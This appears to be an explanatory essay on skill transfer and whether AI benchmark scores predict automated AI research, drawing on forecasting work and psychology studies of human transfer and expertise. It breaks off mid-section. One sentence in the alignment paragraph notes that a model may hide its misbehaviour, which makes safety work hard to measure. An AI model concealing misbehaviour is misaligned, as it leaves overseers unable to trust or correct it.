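# Skill transfer and the forecasting of AI research automation

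## What it means for one skill to predict another

Skill transfer is the effect of practice at one task on performance at another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, largely to find out what schooling and training achieve. People who forecast AI development now ask a related question, whether an AI model's success at programming, mathematics and short research exercises predicts success at AI research itself. The question mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge quantities of text and can write and run code. A model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks much the same to a person.

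AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing AI, from choosing ideas to running and interpreting experiments. Many experts expect that full automation would speed up AI progress enormously, because each generation of systems would help to build the next. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes how forecasters usually estimate the date by extending a line on a graph. Epoch AI argues that these lines follow whatever is easy to measure. Some forecasters extend the growth in computing power, while others extend the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The *AI 2027* scenario extended the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to estimate a date for "superhuman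 coders", and used that date to forecast automated research.

A forecaster uses results on some tasks, called proxy tasks, to predict performance on a target task, here a piece of AI research. Forecasters use proxies because the target is hard to score, and scoring it may be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

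### Benchmarks, checkable tasks and profiles

Most proxy results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmark builders prefer checkable tasks, whose results a computer can quickly judge right or wrong, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Hard-to-check tasks need expert judgment or a long wait. One example is judging whether a research direction deserved a year of a team's time, which the team may still disagree about after the year is over.

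Developers also like checkable tasks because they can train models on them. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. Models therefore get a lot of practice at the kind of task that is easiest to put in a benchmark, so their benchmark scores probably overstate slightly how well they do on other tasks.

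A single score also hides a model's capability profile, its pattern of strong and weak performance across kinds of task. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that most AI evaluations average the answers, which assumes that every question is equally informative about capability. In one model from educational testing, a question requires a set of skills, and a person who lacks any of them will normally fail it. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. If research projects are like this, the weakest necessary skill decides the result, and an AI model's high average over coding and mathematics doesn't show whether it has a necessary skill that the benchmarks don't test. More generally, Jo and Wilson argue that a score is an inference about capability, and that this inference presupposes some theory of what it takes to be capable.

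### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer from far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a closely related domain, as when studying algebra improves someone's geometry. Far transfer is to a loosely related domain, as if studying algebra improved someone's Chinese. They acknowledge that the distinction is a matter of judgment, but think most cases are easy to classify. For example, if someone practices a memory exercise that involves spotting items that match the one two steps earlier, improving at the three-step version is near transfer, while improving on an IQ test is far transfer.

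Even when two skills seem clearly related, it is harder to judge whether they are similar for AI models, because people rely on what feels similar to humans. Debugging a web server and debugging the training of a neural network seem similar to a programmer, but we need experiments to find out whether they are similar for a language model.

### Four claims about two tasks

Someone who remarks that skill at task A "carries over" to task B, or "predicts" it, might mean any of these:

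- *The ranking claim:* models that score higher on A also score higher on B.
- *The level claim:* a given score on A implies a given success rate on B.
- *The pace claim:* progress on A and progress on B keep the same pace.
- *The training claim:* training a model on A improves it at B.

Only the training claim is about transfer as psychologists use the term. The other three are about what an observer can infer from scores, regardless of what produced them.

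Someone who has established only the ranking claim can easily argue as if they had established the rest. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, A is a benchmark of short programming problems that a computer marks, and B is a set of research projects that experts mark.

| Model | Released | Success on A | Success on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | Year 1 | 30% | 1% |
| Birch | Year 2 | 60% | 3% |
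| Cedar | Year 3 | 78% | 6% |
| Elm | Year 3 | 80% | 20% |
| Elm after extra training on A | (experiment) | 92% | 20% |

The four released models come in the same order on both tests, so the ranking claim holds. The level claim fails because Cedar and Elm are only two points apart on A, but Elm succeeds at more than three times as many research projects. A forecaster who knew only that a new model had scored 79% on A could not tell whether to expect about 6% or about 20% on B.

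The pace claim also fails. Between the first and second years, the best score on A rose by 30 points and the best score on B rose by 2. The next year, A's gain fell to 20 points while B's grew to 17, so extrapolating from A's scores would have missed the jump in B. The last row is a counterexample to the training claim, since extra practice on A raised the score on A by 12 points and did not raise the score on B.

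The ranking can hold even if training on A does nothing for B, because developers rarely improve a model in only one respect. A new model is often larger than the last one and has learned from more and better data, and these changes raise both scores. The ranking therefore depends on developers continuing to work in that way. If a rival lab released a model that scored 85% on A and 30% on B, the drilled version of Elm would beat it on A and lose to it on B, and the ranking claim would also be false.

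People show a similar pattern. Chess masters and expert musicians appear to be more intelligent, on average, than the general population. This correlation can come from who takes up chess or music and who persists with it, in which case it is very weak evidence about the effect of lessons. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments on teaching chess and music and found that the apparent benefits shrank as the quality of the experiments rose. They concluded that far transfer rarely occurs.

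The level claim can also hold when the pace claim fails. Suppose a research project consists of ten steps, each as hard as one problem in benchmark A, and failing any step means failing the project. If a model's chance of success at each step is *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is *p*¹⁰. A model at 50% on A then finishes about 0.1% of projects, a model at 80% finishes about 11%, and a model at 95% finishes about 60%. The level claim is exactly true here, because the score on A determines the success rate on projects. But going from 50% to 80% on A raises that rate by only 11 points, while the next 15 points on A raise it by 49. Steady improvement on the benchmark would therefore produce years of near-failure at research followed by a sudden jump.

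Knowing that the best programmer among the models will probably also be the best researcher helps someone choose a model, but it doesn't give a forecaster a date. To get a date from a trend on A, a forecaster needs the level claim, the pace claim, or some substitute for them. The training claim is relevant to a different dispute about whether more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will eventually produce good researchers.

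### Order survives more easily than level

A real example comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Computer-vision researchers competed on the same test images for years. Recht and colleagues then built a new test for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original method for collecting the photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that the programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new test but ranked in the same order.

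Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in how the new photographs were chosen. They doubted that researchers had tuned their programs to the old photographs, because the drop was smaller for the newer and more accurate programs. The choice of test does seem to matter a lot. On one version of the new test, which counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses, the ten best programs lost less than one percentage point, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

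Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe a case that bears on the pace of progress. When experts relabelled ImageNet pictures and allowed several correct labels for each, the gains of one program over another shrank. The programs and pictures were the same, so a good part of the apparent progress had depended on the marking scheme. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is much stronger evidence of which program is better than of how often a program will be right.

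*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests BenchPress, a method for predicting language models' unmeasured benchmark scores. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions ranked the pair correctly 92.1% of the time. For gaps of at least two points, the figure was 88.0%. Predictions this accurate would save evaluators a lot of money, but every score came from a benchmark, so the result shows only that proxies predict other proxies. Predicting a target that has no scores at all is harder.

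### Chains of inference

Forecasters usually take several steps to get from a benchmark score to a prediction about AI research. They might argue that a high score shows coding skill, that a model with this skill will speed up engineers at an AI company, and that faster engineering means faster research. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step can still leave the whole argument unsupported, because what one study measured may differ from what the next study started from, and often the two are connected only by a shared word such as "coding".

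If one study finds that benchmark scores predict success at repairing public software, and another finds that engineers at a company work faster with a coding tool, we still can't conclude that the next rise in benchmark scores will speed up that company's research. The engineers may have worked on quite different code and had colleagues review the results, and their research may now be limited by a shortage of computing power. Reynolds gives an example from law. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of invented answers because they had built the tools to work from retrieved documents, but researchers who tested the tools found invented answers to more than 17% of queries.

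Another difficulty, which Reynolds takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on induction, is that the same successes fit several descriptions of the skill behind them. A model that solves 80% of a set of programming problems may be good at programming in general, or only at problems that come with a clear statement and a set of tests, or only at problems that resemble its training data. All three descriptions fit the benchmark results, but they lead to different predictions about an untidy research project where nobody has written the tests. Adding a thousand more problems of the same sort might not help to choose between them. That requires varying the features that might explain the model's success, or testing the model on the target task itself.

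### What AI research consists of

Trying the target requires some idea of what is in it. Epoch AI's proposal takes its name from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks and that economists use to study automation. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague for the purpose: one listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI therefore drew up a separate list of more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company, in six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the same list to sort the company's own use of coding agents, gives the phases as follows:

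- *Decide:* choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- *Design:* develop research ideas and specifications for the engineering.
- *Build:* write the code and assemble the datasets.
- *Run:* carry out training and evaluation runs, look after the hardware and keep models available to users.
- *Analyze:* interpret experiments, study models and their use, and follow work done elsewhere.
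- *Communicate:* pass on findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Epoch AI divides each phase into smaller tasks. Run, for example, includes monitoring a training run and fixing problems that arise, which is a different job from maintaining a large computer cluster. Epoch AI split a task wherever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, and took particular care over tasks that require research "taste", such as deciding whether a training method deserves a larger trial. It also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement. It calls these ratings quite subjective.

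The list helps show what benchmarks leave out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, which belongs mostly to Build, and have little on generating research ideas or choosing among them. Real projects also have vaguer goals than benchmark tasks, last longer, and need coordination with other projects. Chan and colleagues infer that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. They therefore accept something like the ranking claim above but doubt the level claim.

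Epoch AI's list is limited because it describes how people do AI research now, and AI systems might not need every task on it. For example, a human researcher writes a memo to tell colleagues what an experiment found, but AI systems may have other ways to share results. Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, in which case the list would need to be revised.

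Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of the daily work is the same as in capabilities research. Someone who wants to know whether a training method makes models deceptive still has to write code, assemble data, run the training and interpret the results. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. The overlap is probably greatest in Build and Run. A researcher needs different knowledge to decide which experiments would be informative about a model's intentions and to judge what the results mean, and someone trying to raise a benchmark score may never need that knowledge. Success is also harder to measure, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues think that AI may therefore speed up safety research less than capabilities research, and they recommend that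 companies track the automation of each separately.

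## Training studies in people: how far practice spreads

The training claim is the easiest of the four to test with an experiment. Psychologists measure how well people do task B, have them practise task A until they clearly improve at it, then measure B again. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, used this method to find out whether practice improves general faculties such as attention and judgement, or only the task practised.

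### Identical elements

In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses, they had become much more accurate. They then guessed the areas of other shapes without any feedback. They had improved less on these than on rectangles like the ones they had practised with, and some had not improved on the other shapes at all.

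Accuracy could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for an area of 42. One such jump could easily be luck, since there were only ten guesses at each size, but Thorndike and Woodworth checked six sets of guesses and found that four had too many jumps to be due to luck. In another experiment, people practised going through a page and marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and then looked for other kinds of words.

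They concluded from experiments like these that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. For example, someone who has learned what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can judge a triangle's area by comparing it with that rectangle. Someone who has noticed that they tend to guess low can correct for it with any shape. On this view, "attention" is a name for many particular abilities, and improving one needn't improve the others.

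The experiments had few participants and no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement on the test shapes may have come from taking the test twice. That slightly strengthens the case against practice spreading widely. A more serious problem is that the theory doesn't specify what counts as an element. If an element can be anything from a remembered rectangle to a habit of self-correction, we can find a shared one whenever practice transfers and deny there was one whenever it doesn't.

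The theory does better as a prediction that transfer fades as tasks become less alike. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) pooled 41 studies, with 2,375 children, of training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. Children who practised working-memory exercises improved more on other memory tests the more closely those tests resembled the exercises.

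### Nine kinds of distance

Psychologists still disagree about how common transfer is. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a literature in which some researchers find transfer very hard to demonstrate and others think it is everywhere, if we know where to look. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute much of this disagreement to researchers using "far transfer" to mean different things. They distinguish nine dimensions of transfer, three about what transfers and six about the circumstances. The table illustrates them with the example of a pupil who learns in a physics lesson to change only one variable at a time.

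| Dimension | Close to the lesson | Far from the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned skill | Repeating the same steps | Applying the general principle |
| Performance change | Doing the steps faster | Choosing a better approach |
| Memory demands | The teacher says which method to use | The pupil has to think of it |
| Knowledge domain | Another physics experiment | A failed cake recipe |
| Physical context | The same classroom | A kitchen |
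| Temporal context | The same day | Years later |
| Functional context | Schoolwork | A hobby |
| Social context | Working alone, as before | Working in a group |
| Modality | A written exercise, as before | Building something |

A pupil might succeed with the cake if a teacher suggested the method, but fail at a second physics experiment a year later. Barnett and Ceci therefore think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. This objection applies to the meta-analyses below, which each estimate one.

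### Knowing a solution and not using it

The row on memory demands matters a lot. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. A good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

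Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so the general splits up his army and sends the groups down different roads to arrive together. Of the students who had the story in front of them and were told to use it, 76% produced at least part of the ray solution, compared with 8% of students who had no story. The figure was 49% for a version in which the general used the same plan for a parade, a problem less like the doctor's.

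Gick and Holyoak then made the connection less obvious. Students memorised three stories, including the fortress story, for what they thought was a memory experiment, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who weren't given this hint, 3 did, but 2 of those gave only part of it and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

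These groups were small, but a further experiment gave a similar result. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the tumour problem before any hint and 76% had solved it by the end. Some had already spent ten minutes on the problem before reading the story, but they were no more likely than the others to see the connection. Pedone (2001) puts the typical results of this line of research at about 10% with no story, about 30% with a story and no hint, and roughly another 50% after the hint.

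Working out the general's plan themselves didn't reliably help students either. In another experiment, students read only the general's problem and suggested solutions, then tried the tumour problem with a hint that the first problem might be useful. Of the 22 who thought of splitting up the army, 9 then thought of splitting up the rays.

A second example seems to help. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe experiments in which students read two stories with the same underlying plan and wrote down what the stories had in common. The more of the plan a student's description captured, the more likely the student was to solve the tumour problem, with or without a hint. This may be partly because students who describe the plan well are also better at solving problems. Catrambone and Holyoak note that in most such experiments the problem came immediately after the stories, which makes the connection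 about as easy to notice as possible.

If a study finds no transfer, the training may have taught nothing useful for the new task, or people may have learned something useful but not thought to use it. A test with a hint can distinguish these cases, but most training studies don't include one.

### Chess, music and memory exercises

Advocates of chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises often claim that practice strengthens a general ability, such as working memory or reasoning, which then helps with schoolwork of every kind. This is a bolder claim than the one Gick and Holyoak tested. A better working memory should help with arithmetic whether or not the child sees a connection between arithmetic and the exercises, so failing to notice the connection would do little to explain a lack of improvement.

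Sala and Gobet's meta-analyses tested this claim on children and young adolescents. The table gives trained children's average advantage, in standard deviations, on tests of other cognitive skills and school subjects. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale, so 0.2 corresponds to 3 IQ points.

| Training | All studies | Control group with no activity | Control group with another activity |
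| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last two columns differ because chess lessons also give a child a new and exciting activity, and the child may expect to become cleverer and try harder on the final test. If the other children carry on as usual, all of this is counted as an effect of chess. Giving them drama lessons or a different computer game means they have something new too, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of chess itself.

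The memory results suggest that giving the control group an activity does not remove every effect. On memory tests similar to the exercises (near transfer), children with working-memory training were ahead by 0.46 when the control group did nothing special and by 0.44 when it had an activity. Far transfer mostly disappeared when the control group had an activity.

Too few studies of this kind have tested chess, but London's Institute of Education ran a large trial. It randomly assigned school classes so that 1,965 children aged nine and ten had a year of chess lessons and 1,900 did not. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well on tests of mathematics, science and literacy. The delay makes this result less decisive, as does the limited room for improvement in mathematics, where about half the children scored above 75%.

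### Pooling the pooled studies

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of other meta-analyses. It covered 21,968 participants and included working-memory training in four groups (typical children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults), as well as video games, music, chess, and games that involve physical exercise.

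The typical study had about 20 people per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 0.8 or 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.3 requires about 175 people per group, and almost no study had that many. Journals are also more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect. Sala and colleagues therefore looked at how reported effects grew as studies became less precise, and used this to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

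| | No correction | Control groups with an activity only | Corrected for publication bias | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near transfer: memory training to other memory tests | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer: all kinds of training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition". The last figure looks so exact partly because of their method. When their test found no clear evidence of a positive effect, they generally chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero, which pulls the results towards zero and towards each other. This choice matters little, because the studies with active control groups average only 0.04 before the correction.

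The results are also a partial answer to Barnett and Ceci. After the corrections, the effects hardly vary between tests or kinds of training, whereas we would expect them to vary a lot if "far transfer" mixed together very different things. But these studies cover only part of the nine dimensions. They all tested for effects in distant domains immediately after training, so they provide little evidence about, for example, how well people apply a principle years later in a familiar domain.

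Even the near transfer may be less than it appears. Sala and colleagues suspect that training doesn't enlarge working memory and only makes people better at a certain type of test. A larger working memory should also have helped with reasoning and schoolwork, but the training improved neither.

### The dispute over music

In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) argue that music is an exception. They reanalysed Sala and Gobet's 2020 meta-analysis of music lessons, which covered 54 studies and 6,984 children. It had found an average effect of 0.18 overall and 0.06 in studies where the control group did another activity.

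Their main objection is that some of those activities trained the skill being tested. In some studies the control group practised picking out the sounds in words, and then both groups were tested on it. The control children needed only near transfer to do well, while the music children needed far transfer, so music lessons may have helped a lot even if the groups scored the same. Sala and Gobet had removed tests of musical skill because those would favour the music groups, but had not removed the tests that favoured the control groups.

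Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 most lopsided comparisons, 18 of which involved the sounds of words, and the overall effect became 0.21. When they also removed studies that had not tested the children beforehand, it was 0.24. Neither analysis showed a statistically significant difference between studies with active and inactive control groups.

They also question Sala and Gobet's finding that the effect vanishes when researchers assign children to groups at random. That finding depended on removing five unusual results, but Sala and Gobet's own program flagged nine. With all nine removed, random assignment no longer made a significant difference.

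The objection about control groups seems right, because an activity meant to control for excitement and expectations shouldn't also teach the skills being tested. But the reanalysis doesn't establish that music lessons work. Its estimate of 0.21 still includes many studies whose control groups did nothing, which are the most open to placebo effects. Relatively few studies gave the control group another activity, so the lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of study is weak evidence that their results agree. Two other recent meta-analyses found effects of 0.26 and 0.28, but they draw on many of the same studies.

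The disagreement is therefore over whether music lessons raise IQ by around three or four points or not at all. Bigand and Tillmann themselves call the effect small, but argue that it is worthwhile because music is cheap and enjoyable. They also think the second-order analysis should be redone, since it includes music studies with the same problem. Redoing it is a good idea, but would not obviously change the results for memory training or video games.

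### Learning to program

Programming involves breaking problems down, which is useful almost everywhere. In 1980 Seymour Papert argued that children who learned the programming language LOGO would get better at mathematics and at learning in general. In *Far Transfer*, Sala and Gobet (2017) consider this unlikely, citing earlier research on LOGO.

Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, are more positive. They pooled 539 results from 105 studies and found an average benefit of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.61). Near transfer was strong, at 0.75, but with a wide interval of 0.39 to 1.11. Far transfer was moderate. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of courses in LOGO, BASIC and Pascal, found a similar overall benefit of 0.41.

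The programming result is the best evidence for far transfer from a single subject, but it is easy to overrate. The 0.49 is an average over all the studies, regardless of what their control groups did, so we should compare it with the 0.34 for chess, not with the near-zero results from stricter comparisons. But the programming average is higher than those for chess and music, so some effect might well remain under similarly strict comparisons.

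If some effect remains, identical elements could explain much of it. A child who writes a program to draw a hexagon uses angles, variables and repeated steps, which also come up in mathematics lessons. Mathematics therefore has more in common with programming than with playing the violin, and some of what researchers count as far transfer may be fairly near.

### A year of school

The strongest evidence that training can raise performance on a wide range of tests comes from ordinary schooling. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because cleverer children stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, gathered 42 datasets with 615,812 participants from studies designed to get around this problem. They estimate that an additional year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The studies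 were of three kinds:

- *Earlier test scores.* Researchers compare people who had the same intelligence score when young but went on to get different amounts of education, and test them again later.
- *Changes in the law.* In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, and different municipalities made the change at different times. Men from places that had already changed got more schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability. When they took the army's intelligence test, each extra year turned out to be worth about 3.7 points.
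- *Cut-off dates.* Children born just before and just after the date for starting school are almost the same age but are a school year apart. A study of over 12,000 Israeli children found that a year of school improved scores on all twelve of its tests, by around twice as much as a year of age did.

None of these methods is as good as assigning children to school at random. An early test score misses some of what keeps people in education, such as ambition or wealthy parents. In the cut-off studies, 38 of the 86 results came from tests of things that schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic, and improvement on those is hardly far transfer. The studies of legal changes are more convincing. Only 7 of their 30 results came from such tests, and people were about 48 on average when tested, so the benefits had apparently lasted for decades.

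### Why school might succeed where exercises fail

Sala and colleagues accept that education consistently raises general ability, but they argue that if years of demanding schoolwork raise it only modestly, a few weeks of training can hardly do more.

Suppose that a school year contains 900 hours of lessons, that each hour is equally useful, and that the whole year adds 3.7 IQ points, as in Norway. Thirty hours would then add about a tenth of a point, which is too small to detect in a study with 20 children per group, or even 2,000. So the results on schooling and on short courses don't contradict each other, and the difference between them might be mostly due to the number of hours.

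Variety probably matters too. A memory exercise repeats a few elements thousands of times, whereas school teaches vocabulary, fractions, maps, how to follow written instructions, and how to keep going with a dull problem. An intelligence test probably draws on several of these. School can therefore raise scores on many tests through a lot of near transfer, without strengthening any single general ability.

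Varied practice may also make people better at noticing when something they know applies. A pupil who uses proportions in cooking, map reading and chemistry has more chances to see what the three have in common than one who does the same worksheet every day. The experiments with two stories offer some support for this, but they were short and used a narrow range of problems.

Nobody has yet established how much each of these contributes. The Neuroscience News article *One Year of School Comes with An IQ Bump* quotes Ritchie and Tucker-Drob as saying that the next step is to uncover the mechanisms, including which parts of education are most responsible. Comparing pupils who spend the same number of hours on few subjects or on many would help, because an extra year of school changes both the hours and the variety.

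## Human experts outside their specialty

Most of the training courses in those experiments lasted a few weeks, whereas experts have practised for years. If long practice at one thing builds a general ability, experts should have it. Psychologists have tested this by giving experts tasks outside their specialty and comparing their performance with that of specialists and beginners. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of practice than experiments, because people aren't randomly assigned to become chess masters or chemists. But they are closer to a forecaster's problem of predicting how someone with a known record will do at something else.

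### Chess positions and strings of digits

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon gave a chess master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a board with about 25 pieces, then asked them to rebuild the position from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, all three remembered only a few, and the master did no better than the beginner.

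Chase and Simon explained this by chunking, or storing several items in memory as one familiar unit. A castled king behind three pawns, with a rook beside it, is five things for a beginner to remember but only one for a master. The players tended to put down a few related pieces quickly, then pause, as if fetching the next chunk. Simon's estimates of how many such patterns a master knows ranged from about 10,000 to 100,000. These patterns are of little use on a random board, though Gobet and Simon later found that masters still have a small advantage there. This fits the theory, since a few familiar patterns will turn up by chance.

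*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes how a student with an ordinary memory learned to recall long strings of digits. He listened to random digits, one per second, and tried to repeat them in order. At first he could manage 7. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could manage 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to hear the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. When the researchers switched to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about 6.

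The runner's capacity for holding information had apparently not grown, though his digit scores alone would have suggested an extraordinary memory. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter from the US National Academies, similarly concludes from the wider literature that general abilities and strategies are not enough to explain what sets experts apart, and that their extensive knowledge affects what they notice and how they organise it. The same seems true of reading. Zeitz (1990), in *On the Domain Specificity of Expertise in an Ill-Structured Domain*, found that literary experts did better than novices with literary texts but not with a scientific one.

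### A problem about Soviet farming

Research is less like recalling a chess position and more like working out what to do about an unfamiliar problem. Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) gave people a problem of this sort. They were to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture, that harvests had been poor for several years, and that they had to increase them. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in something else, such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, summarise how they differed:

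| | Soviet specialists | Other political scientists | Chemists | Undergraduates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent working out what the problem was | A lot | A lot | Little | Little |
| Proposed solutions | Few and abstract | Few and abstract | Many and concrete | Many and concrete |
| Arguments for the solutions | Long | Short | Short | Short |

The chemists did no better than the undergraduates, although they had spent their careers solving difficult problems. The political scientists from other specialties kept their general approach but couldn't support their proposals in any depth.

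Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the skill of analysing a problem before trying to solve it, which they presumably use all the time in chemistry, but lacked the knowledge to apply it here. It is hard to break "poor harvests" down into causes without knowing how collective farms paid their workers or got their fertiliser. The measures also describe the style of an answer more than its quality. A long argument can be wrong, and nobody could test whether any of the proposals would have improved harvests.

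### Designing experiments in someone else's field

Several studies have asked people to design an experiment, a task much closer to research. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, asked 19 people to plan a study of what people taste in Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a shop's own brand. Four were specialists in the psychology of the senses, three had at least ten years' experience of designing experiments in other areas, three were graduate students and nine were undergraduates. The specialists came up with 4.2 designs on average, the experienced outsiders with 3.0, the graduate students with 2.0 and the undergraduates with 1.0.

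The outsiders had ways of making up for what they didn't know. They imagined running the experiment from start to finish, which often reminded them of a precaution such as varying the order of the drinks. They also went over the same plan repeatedly, filling in details they had first left open. The specialists had little need for this because they already knew suitable methods.

Schunn and Anderson report that other specialists rated the specialists' designs much better than the outsiders', although the outsiders look nearly as good on the preceding evidence alone. The outsiders' designs were perfectly logical but, for various practical reasons, unlikely to work.

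In their own study, Schunn and Anderson let participants run experiments and learn from the results. They recruited four professors who studied memory, six professors of social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon. The two groups of professors had similar publication records, averaging 41 and 36 journal articles, but the memory researchers averaged about 20 works on memory and the others 1.5.

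Participants had to explain why people remember material better if they spread their study out over time, which is called the spacing effect. Schunn and Anderson gave them two explanations to test. One was that people associate a memory with the situation in which they learned it, so spreading study out gives them a wider range of situations to remind them of it. The other was that the mind uses the gaps between encounters with a piece of information to estimate how long it will need to keep it. Participants designed experiments on a computer, which simulated the results. They could vary six features of an experiment, such as the number of study sessions, the time between them and the type of memory test. Schunn and Anderson had programmed the simulation so that the first explanation was wrong and the second was roughly right.

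In the table, the stronger undergraduates are those who scored above the group's median on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university admissions test.

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Stronger undergraduates | Weaker undergraduates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke basic rules for choosing values to compare | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
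| Ran an experiment that was far too easy or too hard for its subjects | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Drew correct conclusions about single features | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

Both groups of professors designed experiments to test the theories and used the results to judge them. More than a third of the undergraduates relied only on their own opinions to judge at least one theory. The professors were also better at telling a real interaction between two features from random noise. Across ten general skills like these, the two groups of professors performed equally well, and much better than the undergraduates.

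Three other skills required knowledge of memory research. A memory researcher knows that results often depend on the type of test, that the delay before the test should be in the same range as the gaps between study sessions, and roughly which conditions would be too easy or too hard. On these skills, the other professors did no better than the undergraduates.

Specialised knowledge helped people reach the right answer. All four memory researchers worked out that the first theory was wrong, but far fewer of the others did. The memory researchers also seemed to need fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.8 for the other professors.

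One group had only four people and the other six, so we can't be confident that their general skills were equal. Schunn and Anderson used an unusually lenient test of statistical significance (p < 0.2) to avoid missing differences between the groups, but this only partly solves the problem. The much larger gap between professors and undergraduates is more reliable. The stronger undergraduates did only slightly better than the weaker ones, which suggests that reasoning ability doesn't explain this gap. That evidence is limited, though, because nearly everyone at Carnegie Mellon is good at mathematics.

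### A larger gap between fields

Social psychologists and memory researchers often work in the same building, so perhaps the other professors did well because the problem looked familiar. Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, tested this by comparing fields that are further apart. They gave two simulated problems to 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial psychology and 33 undergraduates. One problem was to find out how six features of water, such as temperature and acidity, affected bacteria that cause sores on fish. The other was to find out how managers' characteristics affected the objectivity of their staff appraisals.

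The graduate students did about as well in the other field as in their own. They explored a similar range of conditions, took similar notes, and were equally careful not to change several things at once. They changed an average of 1.23 features between experiments, where 1 is ideal, compared with 1.42 for the undergraduates. The graduate students' conclusions were about equally accurate in both fields, though not very accurate in either.

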